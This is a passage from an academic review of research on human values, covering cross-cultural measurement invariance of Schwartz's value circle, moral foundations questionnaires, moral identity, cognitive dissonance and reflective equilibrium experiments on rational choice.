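The observed correlation between tasks and self-reports is 0.1 or less, and noise explains only a minority of the gap. Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for unreliability, and the gap persisted. They also found that the measures' reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. Noise remains a serious possibility for the single decision about mice, because nobody knows how consistently the same participants would decide a second time.

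Bardi and Schwartz favour norms as the explanation for their results. If nearly everyone in an office helps a colleague who asks, helping is weak evidence that a person values benevolence. Skydiving is better evidence of what a person values, because no norm requires it. Fischer also reports that values and behaviour match better where people face few constraints. Norms could well explain why benevolence matches behaviour so poorly, but they don't easily explain the results for risk preference. No social norm governs how far to inflate a simulated balloon, yet people's results on the tasks in Basel and Berlin hardly agreed even with each other.

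For those tasks, the third explanation looks strongest. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences during each task from its instructions and format. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found something similar in two large data sets. Self-reported risk tolerance had a small but consistent positive correlation with memory capacity and skill with numbers. For the tasks, the correlation averaged zero and varied widely with how each task presented its options. Still, laboratory lotteries are an unusual sample of people's conduct. Mental tests show that tasks can agree when they measure something in common, but these tasks may be poor measures of risk preference. The self-reports did predict parts of people's lives.

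An experiment could separate the three explanations if it followed the same people over many occasions, recorded their conduct without relying on self-reports, and included settings whose norms outsiders had rated beforehand as strong or weak. The table shows how the correlation between stated values and conduct should change as the researchers average over more acts.

| Cause of weak agreement | Where norms are strong | Where norms are weak |
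|---|---|---|
| Noisy measures | Rises | Rises |
| Norms | Stays low | Rises |
| No common variable | Stays low | Stays low |

The experiment would need to measure at least two values, such as honesty and thrift, because a rising correlation supports the latent-variable view only if stated honesty predicts honest acts better than it predicts thrifty acts.

### One value, different acts

People who share a value can also disagree about which acts express it. Psychologists call the concrete examples a person associates with a value its instantiations, and *Value Instantiations* (Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues, 2017) argues that they help connect abstract values to specific actions. A British parent who cares about family security may think first of schools, which vary greatly in cost and quality in Britain, while a parent elsewhere may think of locks on the doors. If a researcher counts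 only locks as evidence of the value, the British parent will seem not to act on it.

Hanel, Maio and colleagues, in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for examples of behaviours that express particular values. Among 630 participants, the examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways and also varied a great deal within each country. In a second study, with 677 participants, people could usually tell which value an example belonged to, even when only people in another country had given it.

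Differences of this kind can shrink a correlation considerably. For example, two people may care equally about protecting nature, but one campaigns for nuclear power because it emits little carbon and the other campaigns against it because of the waste. In a hypothetical population, half the people see supporting nuclear power as protecting nature, and among them caring about nature and supporting nuclear power correlate at 0.5. A quarter see it as harming nature, and among them the correlation is −0.5. The remaining quarter see no connection, and among them the correlation is zero. If the groups are otherwise alike, the correlation across the whole population is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, even though the value substantially influences what three in four people do.

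Instantiation therefore lets a defender of the latent-variable view accept weak correlations. The idea has independent support from the finding, described earlier, that values predict attitudes and intentions according to what people believe a behaviour serves. But it also means that a record of a person's acts is not enough by itself to recover her values, because an observer must also know how she connects acts to values. If everyone's connections were private and followed no rule, saying that Ruth values honesty would add nothing to a list of the occasions on which she tells the truth, and the context-bound view would be right. The students' recognition of examples from other countries is evidence that the connections are more orderly than that.

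## Factor structure of value questionnaires across cultures

People who can tell which value a foreigner's example expresses must sort conduct in roughly the same way as the foreigner does. Psychologists test this idea on a much larger scale by giving the same questionnaire to people in dozens of countries and checking whether answers that correlate in one country also correlate in the others.

### Portraits arranged in a circle

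Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people how important abstract values such as honesty, wealth and pleasure were as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so he designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes imaginary people and asks respondents to rate how much each one is like them on a six-point scale. One item, quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature". The items never mention values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, argue that this format suits people who haven't put their values into words, since comparing oneself with others comes naturally.

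Some people rate everything highly, so for many analyses researchers subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. The resulting scores show which values the person puts above others. This "centring" also makes values look slightly opposed. If 19 ratings were unrelated, centring alone would give each pair a correlation of −1/18, or about −0.06.

Schwartz's main claim is that some values can be pursued together while others conflict. A weekend of rock climbing, for example, serves stimulation and hedonism but not security. People who give unusual weight to stimulation should therefore tend to give more weight than others to hedonism and less to security. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Benevolence and universalism (together "self-transcendence") lie opposite power and achievement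 ("self-enhancement"). Self-direction and stimulation ("openness to change") lie opposite security, conformity and tradition ("conservation").

A simplified model shows how much the circle would explain. Give each value a direction on the circle, and suppose that each person leans in some direction with some strength. Her centred rating of a value is the strength of her lean times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, plus something peculiar to that value. If people lean equally often in all directions, and the lean accounts for a share s of the variance in each rating, two values at an angle θ have a correlation of

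s cos θ.

With s = 0.5 (an invented figure) and 19 evenly spaced values, neighbouring values would correlate at 0.47, values at right angles at 0, and opposite values at −0.5. Two numbers, a direction and a strength, would then account for half of what distinguishes Ruth's priorities from other people's. Schwartz's theory is less demanding than this model because it predicts only the order of the values, not their spacing.

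The circle has no natural divisions, as Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out, so researchers can cut it wherever is useful. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divide it into 19 values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. The finer division separates two things that the word "honesty" covers in Ruth's case. Her candour with friends belongs to benevolence–dependability, which means being a trustworthy member of one's own group. Accurate expense claims belong to conformity–rules, which means complying with rules and formal obligations. Perhaps Ruth ranks the first high and the second low. That describes her better, but every value a theory adds also makes it easier to fit any conduct after the fact.

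### How a single item can fail

To compare answers between countries, researchers rely on a measurement model. For one item, the model is

x = τ + λξ + ε.

Here x is the person's answer and ξ is her level on the factor, such as how much she cares about money and possessions. The loading λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of ξ. The intercept τ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer.

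Psychologists check for measurement invariance in three steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

One of the three items for the value "power–resources" describes a person who wants to be wealthy. Suppose that in country A its intercept is 3.0 and its loading 0.8. In country B, the translators chose a word closer to "comfortably off", which more people endorse, so the intercept is 3.6 and scalar invariance fails. Two people, one from each country, who care equally about money will give answers 0.6 apart on average, and a researcher who trusts the item will conclude that people in B care more by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 units. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1, an error that size would move someone from the middle of a population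 to above 77% of it. Averaging the item with two unbiased items that have the same loading reduces the error to 0.25 units.

The same item could fail in worse ways. If the translated word were so bland that nearly everyone agreed with it, its loading in B might drop to 0.2, and metric invariance would fail too. Wanting wealth would then seem only weakly related to, say, career choice in B, even if it mattered as much there as in A. And if people in B thought of wealth mainly as a way to keep a family safe, the item would load with the security items, and configural invariance would fail.

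Researchers need metric invariance to compare correlations between countries, and scalar invariance to compare averages. They judge each step by how well the model fits the data, often using the comparative fit index (CFI), which shows how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated. By convention, a CFI of at least 0.90 is acceptable, and a fall of more than 0.01 after a new requirement is added counts against that requirement.

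### Nineteen values in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch analyzed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, collected with 32 language versions of the questionnaire. Researchers in each country recruited their own participants, from 226 in Romania to 6,867 in the United States, and most of the groups were convenience samples.

They fitted a separate factor model to each of the four quarters of the circle. The model for the six self-transcendence values covers 18 items and has 120 fewer adjustable numbers than there are variances and covariances to reproduce, so there were many ways it could have failed to fit. It met every standard of fit in 48 of the 49 groups. The openness to change model did so in 43 groups, the conservation model in 41, and the self-enhancement model in only 22. The table shows each model's CFI for all 49 groups together, after two corrections to the self-enhancement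 model.

| Values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (corrected) | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Requiring equal loadings reduced fit only slightly in the first three rows, although the drop for openness to change, 0.011, is right at the limit. Requiring equal intercepts failed everywhere, as Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected with so many groups. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier tests of a 21-item version in the European Social Survey also found metric but not scalar invariance, and could distinguish only seven values. Rankings of countries by how much their people value tradition or achievement therefore have a weak basis.

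The self-enhancement model failed mostly because some items were too similar. "Have ambitions" and "be successful", for example, were closer to each other than to the third achievement item, which is about having people recognise one's achievements. In 13 groups, there was evidence that the errors of the first two items were correlated. This is a failure of mediation, since the two answers share something that the factor does not capture. The model was acceptable in every group after corrections of this kind, but the corrected results deserve less weight than the original test because the researchers chose the corrections after seeing where the model failed.

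The model also fitted worse in poorer countries. Its CFI correlated at 0.55 with the United Nations' Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people living with scarcity have less reason to distinguish one kind of self-interest from another. An analysis of European data that Strack and Dobewall quote had also found that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies".

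The 19 values had an average reliability of 0.70, but four had reliability problems. The worst was humility, whose three items had an average reliability of 0.47. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a typical correlation of about 0.23 between two humility items, the same as between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility combines self-restraint with concern for others, so no set of similar items can capture it. They would still keep it in the theory.

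To test whether the values form the predicted circle, the researchers used multidimensional scaling, which places values closer together on a map the more strongly they correlate. In the map for all 49 groups combined, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. The researchers then rotated each group's map to match this one as closely as possible. All 49 matched it well on the first dimension and 40 did on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), reports that the questionnaire also measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants aged 11 to 60.

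Two countries can have the same circular order of values even if the correlations between those values differ. Power and universalism, for example, could conflict sharply in one country and barely in the other. *Relations between higher order basic values* points out that researchers have paid little attention to how these correlations vary from country to country.

### The ranking that nations share

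Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, examined how far nations agree on which values matter most, using ratings of Schwartz's original ten values from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54. Benevolence came first and power last in all three sets. Self-direction and universalism were close behind benevolence, security and conformity were in the middle, and stimulation and tradition were near the bottom. In the 13 nations, one nation's average ratings correlated with those of the others at 0.92 on average, ranging from 0.80 for Chile to 0.97 for white South Africans.

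The African samples were the main exception to the worldwide pattern of value ratings. Their correlation with the worldwide averages was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, but they agreed closely with one another. All the black African samples rated conformity most important and self-direction unusually low, and so did students in Fiji and the Philippines. In six samples, mostly from these countries, respondents did not clearly distinguish several values, which may mean the questionnaire did not suit them. Schwartz and Bardi think the different ranking is real, because other African samples showed it too. The 49-group study does not settle the question, because it included only two African samples, from Ghana and South Africa, and both answered in English.

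Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what groups need to survive. Families must teach children to cooperate, so benevolence comes first. Groups also need people who work and solve problems, which favours self-direction, and they can tolerate self-interest only within limits, which keeps power last. Schwartz and Bardi call this explanation tentative. It is plausible, but it raises a doubt about what the ratings measure. If parents and teachers everywhere praise helpfulness and criticise greed, people may have learned which answers sound good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people who try to make a good impression do not rate values as more important than other people do, and that ratings are related to conduct. But as the previous section explained, that relation is weakest for some of these values, including benevolence.

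A different choice of items might also have produced a different ranking. To test this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each value in half twenty times and compared the ratings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.82 after a correction for the shorter questionnaires, so the ranking does not depend on a few items. But both halves came from the same list, so if the items about power sound greedier than people's real interest in power, both halves will have the same bias.

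Scalar invariance also fails, which complicates comparisons of how different groups rank values. Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that metric invariance is enough for these comparisons. That seems too generous, because a value's rank depends on the average answers to its items, which depend partly on the intercepts. Two groups could care equally about security and still rank it differently because one translation of the security items is easier to agree with. Such shifts are unlikely to explain the top and bottom of the ranking. In the 49 groups, the median centred score was 0.79 for caring about people close to one and −1.40 for power over others, and the middle half of the groups spanned less than half a point on each. In the middle of the ranking, the medians for personal security (0.28) and hedonism (0.23) were so close that a small shift could reverse their order.

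National averages can agree even when individuals hardly do, because averaging removes personal differences. Suppose a common ranking accounts for only a tenth of the variation in how people rate ten values, so that two people's ratings have a correlation of about 0.1. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a correlation of 0.96 between the averages of two groups of 200 such people. Schwartz and Bardi's high correlations therefore do not show that Ruth's ranking resembles anyone else's.

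In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much individuals agree about values. They used three questionnaires, with 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 from representative samples in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines people's values. Values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were highly important everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each culture had its own shared outlook. Conformity also set the African samples apart.

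Researchers often describe this kind of result by the share of the variance in ratings that lies between countries, called the intraclass correlation. Suppose the share for some value is 10% (an illustrative figure), and take two countries whose averages differ by a typical amount. A random person from the country with the higher average will rate the value above a random person from the other country only about 63% of the time. Nationality would then be a weak guide to a person's priorities, consistent with Steinert's report that individuals within a society differ more than societies do. A small share between countries doesn't show that people agree, however, because nearly all the disagreement could be among people in the same country.

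### Moral foundations

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, identified 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and 10 that used moral foundations theory, its main rival in moral psychology. Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, holds that moral judgment rests on a small number of evolved concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant considerations are to right and wrong, and how far they agree with moral statements. The theory is meant to describe all people, but much of the early evidence came from visitors to a website who wanted feedback on their morals. In the key study, 80% of participants were American, and all spoke English.

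In a 2012 survey, students in 27 countries with at least 100 participants each took the 20-item short form. Researchers analysing the data split the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and test the revision on another. The original five-factor model failed in all nine countries of the first set because, in each country, it estimated at least one correlation between two foundations at above 1, which is impossible. This can happen when items from two foundations correlate as strongly as items from the same one, so the model cannot separate the foundations.

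The researchers then revised the model using the pooled answers from the first set, in which only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the foundation they were written for. The revised model produced usable estimates in six of the nine countries in the second set. Its CFI there was 0.87, falling to 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts. In the third set, it worked in two countries, and a further modified version worked in three.

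The survey had weaknesses, including small samples and a fixed order of questions, and the short form has only four items for each foundation. The CFI can also be misleadingly low when items correlate weakly, because the model then has little to improve on. But a correlation above 1 is still impossible. Two other questionnaires did better in the same survey, including a measure of general beliefs about the world that researchers from many countries had worked on together from the start. This suggests that part of the problem was using a questionnaire abroad that Americans had developed largely for English speakers.

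*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested the same short form in 30 societies, and its results supported five foundations, but the loadings differed between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and other societies. Both analyses count against metric invariance, although they support different numbers of factors. The problem can also arise within one population. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch version to 1,496 students and did not recover the five factors. The loadings also differed between men and women.

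*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised moral foundations theory and its questionnaire, which now has 36 items and replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. *The immorality of too much money*, a 2025 study in 20 nations, used the new version and found high reliability for the care items, at 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium. Reliability for purity was 0.68 in both countries. These figures are respectable, but they are not evidence of invariance, because items can correlate with one another in every country and still mean different things in each. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a plan to test the structure and invariance of a German version with about 1,200 people, and contains no results.

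Schwartz's structure has clearly held up better across cultures than the moral foundations. One reason may be that his theory predicts that neighbouring values will nearly merge, whereas moral foundations theory is contradicted if two foundations do.

### What a factor is

Even a questionnaire that passed every test in every country would still describe differences between people, and the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues have stressed that these need not correspond to any process within one person. Ruth and a colleague might both say that the portrait of a loyal friend is very much like them, Ruth because she remembers times when she was loyal and the colleague because his religion teaches loyalty. Their identical scores may predict the same things about them, but we can't infer from the scores that the same thing produced both.

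Peter Molenaar, a psychologist, has pressed a related statistical point, that the structure found by comparing people can differ from the structure of one person's changes over time. Suppose researchers ask many people every month how much they care about tradition and conformity. Differences between people's long-run levels make up 80% of the variance in each rating, and those levels have a correlation of 0.6. Monthly fluctuations make up the other 20%, and they have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because a person absorbed in family customs thinks less about other rules. A survey taken in a single month would find a correlation of

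0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.38.

The two values would look like allies although, within each person, one rose when the other fell.

The best evidence that the circle also describes individuals is the coordinated change over the life course that Steinert reports. A pattern of differences between people would not require such change. But the studies behind it usually measure many people on a few occasions, so they describe how changes differ between people. Estimating the structure for Ruth alone would require many measurements of her. Even with 50 monthly questionnaires, which would take more than four years, the margin of error on a single correlation near zero would be about ±0.28. If her priorities hardly moved in that time, there would be almost no variation to correlate.

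Network models offer another explanation for why answers correlate, in which items cause one another directly, without a hidden variable. Someone who wants wealth may come to want status because rich people get it, and then want more wealth to maintain that status. If three answers all correlate with one another at 0.5, a common factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each item reproduces the correlations perfectly, and so does a network in which each answer reinforces the other two. With three items, the factor model has three loadings to match three correlations, so it will usually match them whatever produced them. That is why *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, which examined each of the 19 values separately, could not test configural invariance.

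Schwartz and Cieciuch avoided this problem by testing several values at once. But a network with tight clusters of items and weaker links between clusters would produce much the same pattern as their factors, and they offer a network explanation for one of their own results. In five groups, the item about having people recognise one's achievements was also associated with the items about power over others. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who win recognition gain influence. On this explanation, one goal leads to the other, so the two answers need no common source.

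Researchers could test the network account against the factor account by persuading people that wealth matters less than they thought, for a reason unrelated to status, and measuring whether they then cared less about status too. On the network account, they should. On the simplest factor account, only their answer about wealth should change, because the factor behind the other items has not been altered. Surveys taken at one time cannot distinguish the two accounts. If the network account is right, a person's values could form a coherent system with no single variable behind it, and the strict version of the latent-variable view would be false.

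The third doubt is about wording. The management researcher Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues argue that much of the structure in survey answers comes from the meaning of the questions. Anyone who understands the language will answer "be wealthy" and "have the power that money can bring" in similar ways, whatever their values. Schwartz and Cieciuch's results give this some support, since the items with correlated errors were those closest in meaning. The objection may extend to the circle, with security and stimulation on opposite sides partly because a safe life and an exciting one are close to opposites in ordinary language.

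Finding the circle in 32 languages is weaker evidence than it seems that motives produce it. Translators had other people translate their versions back into English, and Schwartz checked these until he was satisfied that the meaning had survived. If similarities in the items' meanings produce the circle, it should therefore survive translation too. A better test would predict the correlations between items from their meanings alone, for example with a computer program that compares texts, and draw the circle from those predictions. If this reproduced the circle found in people's answers, researchers would have little reason to attribute it to motives.

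However, two people can agree that the nature items mean nearly the same thing and disagree completely about whether nature matters. The items' similar meaning explains why one person's answers to them resemble one another, but not why one sister rates them all 2 and the other rates them all 5, or why a partner's description of someone's behavior would agree with that person's values.

### Structure, priorities and values

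The claim that people everywhere share a structure of values has the strongest support, at least for Schwartz's circle and for the mostly literate, often student populations that researchers have sampled. If it is right, someone in Lima who cares unusually much about tradition will probably care less than her neighbours about stimulation, and the same is true in Helsinki. People in the two cities may still differ in how much they care about either value. Given the wording objection, it also remains unclear how much of the structure comes from motives.

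The evidence for shared priorities is good at the two ends of the ranking, where benevolence is high and power low in nearly every national average. It is weaker for the middle of the ranking and for much of Africa. Respondents rate how important each value is in general, so the ratings do not show whom they think benevolence should favour when there is not enough for everyone.

A questionnaire cannot easily test whether people share the values themselves, in Rokeach's sense of a common list, because every respondent gets the same list. Schwartz and Bardi report that researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values that they thought were important in their own culture and missing from the survey. The additions all correlated with the kinds of value already on it. This is reasonable evidence that the list omits no major kind of value, but it depends on the researchers' own ideas of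 what was missing.

The questionnaires provide little evidence about whether a person's values are the same in every part of her life, because their portraits describe what matters to someone in general. Researchers could test this by asking one person to answer the questionnaire three times, as she is with friends, at work and as a donor. On the latent-variable view, her position on the circle of values should stay roughly the same if the wording accounts for what is relevant in each setting. On the context-bound view, her position could change a lot, and her ordinary questionnaire score would be an average that doesn't describe her in any of those settings.

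## Moral identity, dissonance reduction and reflection

Even if Ruth's concerns began as separate habits, they could grow into one system as she ages. She might come to see herself as an honest person and so be as honest on her expense forms as she is with her friends. She might adjust her opinions to fit what she does, or notice that two of her judgments conflict and give one up.

### Priorities over twenty years

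E. Lowell Kelly gave questionnaires to 300 engaged couples in the 1930s and tested most of them again in 1954. After he corrected for unreliable measurement, people's earlier and later scores on a test of values (how much they cared about religion, art, money and so on) correlated at roughly 0.5. Their attitudes to particular subjects, such as marriage and housekeeping, correlated at only about 0.1. Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) gave a similar test of six values to 203 gifted children of about 13 and repeated it twenty years later. The average correlation was 0.37 when they compared people with one another on each value. The median was 0.57 when they compared each person's profile of six scores with their own earlier profile. The 0.57 may partly reflect priorities that most people share, since these would make anyone's two profiles look alike.

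Adults' values change little over shorter periods. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that people who gave a value more weight than others did at the start usually still did at the end.

A correlation of 0.5 between people's values measured twenty years apart is consistent with two patterns. Values might drift a little every year, with each year's values correlating at 0.966 with the previous year's. The correlation would then be 0.90 after three years, 0.5 after twenty and 0.25 after forty. Or half of the variation between people might be permanent and the other half temporary, in which case the correlation would still be 0.5 after forty years. Only the second pattern suggests a fixed core, and distinguishing the two takes a study that lasts most of a working life.

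Neither pattern would show that a person's concerns have merged, because Ruth could be candid with friends and careless with forms for forty years. To detect merging, researchers have to compare contexts at different ages. Krettenauer, Murua and Jia (2016) asked 252 people aged 14 to 65 how important moral values were to their sense of self in the family, at school or work, and in the community. The differences between contexts were largest at about age 25 and smaller among older people, as one would expect if concerns merge in adulthood. But the researchers questioned each person only once, so the older participants may always have been more consistent across contexts. People may also learn to describe themselves more consistently without behaving more consistently.

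### Moral identity

Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. The psychologist Augusto Blasi argued in the 1980s that people want to act consistently with their sense of self, so someone who sees honesty as part of herself has a reason to be honest everywhere. This desire for consistency could turn habits tied to particular situations into a general value.

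*The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (Aquino and Reed, 2002) introduced the usual measure of moral identity. Respondents read nine traits (caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind), imagine a person who has them, and rate their agreement with ten statements. Five statements measure internalization, or how much having the traits matters to the respondent's sense of self. The other five measure symbolization, or how much the respondent displays the traits to others, for example through activities and clothes. In one of the paper's studies, internalization predicted who actually gave food to the needy.

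Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, with a margin of error of about 0.03. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports found stronger links. The average is almost the same as Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 between different honesty tests, so an observer can predict a person's moral behaviour about as well by asking how central morality is to her as by watching her once in a different setting.

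Moral identity could correlate more strongly with conduct in general than with single acts. If these studies measured single acts that correlated with one another at 0.23, moral identity could correlate with the average of a great many acts at up to 0.22/√0.23, or about 0.46. That would be a substantial influence, though Hertz and Krettenauer also found that moral identity predicts conduct no better than other psychological measures.

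The questionnaire cannot show that moral identity unifies anyone's values, because respondents answer about nine traits together and never say where those traits apply. Ruth would score highly, and her strong moral identity gives her a motive to file exact claims but also a motive to decide that padding a claim is not really lying.

### Changing one's mind to fit one's conduct

The second response is an example of dissonance reduction. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold two beliefs that clash, such as "I am honest" and "I have just lied", and that they relieve the discomfort by changing whichever is easiest to change. Since Ruth can't undo last month's claim, she is likely to change her opinion of it.

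In their 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. They then paid some of the students $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later the students rated how enjoyable they had found the tasks, from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 in a group who had told no lie. On Festinger's account, $20 was reason enough for a small lie, whereas the students paid $1 lacked that reason and reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. There were only 20 students in each group.

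Later experimenters mostly replaced the lie with an essay. A participant writes in favour of something she opposes, and the experimenter either stresses that she is free to refuse or simply tells her to write it. Dissonance theory predicts that her attitude will move further when she feels free, because she then feels responsible for the essay. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, using a procedure based on an essay experiment by Croyle and Cooper rather than on the 1959 study. Stressing the freedom to refuse made no significant difference to participants' attitudes. However, people who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

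There is still evidence that arguing for a position changes people's own minds, but not that discomfort about a free choice is the reason. The writers may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Another explanation, which Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, is that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Someone who notices herself defending a policy concludes that she can't mind it much.

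A second line of research concerns ordinary choices. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings usually rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. For half a century, psychologists took this as evidence that people justify a choice by adjusting their preferences.

Chen and Risen (2010) proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings of chosen and rejected options can spread apart even when no preference has changed. Suppose that Ruth's true liking for any poster is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and that each rating she gives is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. She rates two posters 5 each. Their true values are then 4 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, or 6 and 6, all equally likely. If she takes the one she likes better, and picks at random when she likes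 them equally, the poster she takes has an average true value of 5.5 and the other 4.5. Her second ratings will differ by one point on average, though her liking for both has stayed the same. Her choice gave the researcher information about her liking that the first ratings lacked.

The remedy is a comparison group who rate the options twice and choose afterwards. Their choice cannot have influenced either rating, so any spread they show is the artefact. Only a larger spread among people who chose after the first rating and before the second counts as change. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies whose designs avoided the problem and found that choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations. This moderate effect is more reliable than the one Festinger's followers looked for in essay-writing experiments.

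In choice-blindness experiments, people who accepted a rejected face as their own choice were more likely to pick it the next time. They had never made that choice, so it can't have revealed what they liked, and their belief that they had made it seems to have created the preference. This counts against the view that choosing only helps people discover preferences they already had, though comparing two posters closely may still reveal merits that a quick rating missed.

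Dissonance reduction makes a person's beliefs more consistent, but it resolves one conflict at a time, by whatever change is easiest. If Ruth decides that padding is not lying, her account of herself becomes more coherent, but her conduct is as inconsistent as before. The process can therefore lead people to answer a questionnaire as if they held a unified value when they do not.

### Rules people endorse and break

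Reflection is more deliberate. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a method for it, which Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person begins with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until the two agree. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. The method doesn't guarantee that different people, or even one person on two occasions, will reach the same result.

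A famous example in economics involves the statistician Leonard Savage. In a lottery with 100 tickets, option A pays $1 million on every ticket. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Many people choose A. In a second choice, option C pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 and nothing on the rest, while option D pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on the rest. Here many people choose D.

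Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes A should take C. Savage's theory included this rule, the sure-thing principle, but he broke it when the economist Maurice Allais gave him such a problem in 1952. On reflection, Savage changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, since certainty has some value and only A offers it.

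Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, asked 29 students to make imaginary choices of this kind, then gave each an argument against the pattern they had chosen. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern afterwards. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed this in larger samples. In one of their experiments, 147 people chose for real money, and reflection led similar numbers to switch in each direction. Thirty-two of the 60 who had broken the rule obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's.

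Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people whether they endorsed six rules of rational choice before showing them any conflict between the rules and their own choices. They explained the rules with coloured circles instead of formulas. Endorsing a rule meant letting it make some of the participant's later choices, with money at stake. About 85% endorsed each rule, and only about 10% endorsed its reverse (such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A"), which suggests that people were not just agreeing with everything. People who endorsed a rule were no more likely to follow it, as they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it.

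Participants then saw each conflict between the rules they had endorsed and the choices they had made, and could change either or neither. In one case, a participant chose a 20% chance of $10 ("black") over a 40% chance of $6 ("grey") and a 20% chance of $7 ("white"). Offered only black and grey, the participant chose grey. This breaks the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice.

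| Rule broken | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferences do not run in a circle | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, a relative of the sure-thing principle | 34% | 16% | 47% |

(The remaining cases include people who changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

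Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards holds for some of the rules at best. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that people were reliably more willing to fit their choices to a sensible rule than to its reverse for only the first two single rules in the table. In a new online experiment on the first rule, 451 participants corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. In the original laboratory experiment, the figures were 71% and 17%. However, half of the online participants had endorsed the reverse rule, so some may not have been paying much attention.

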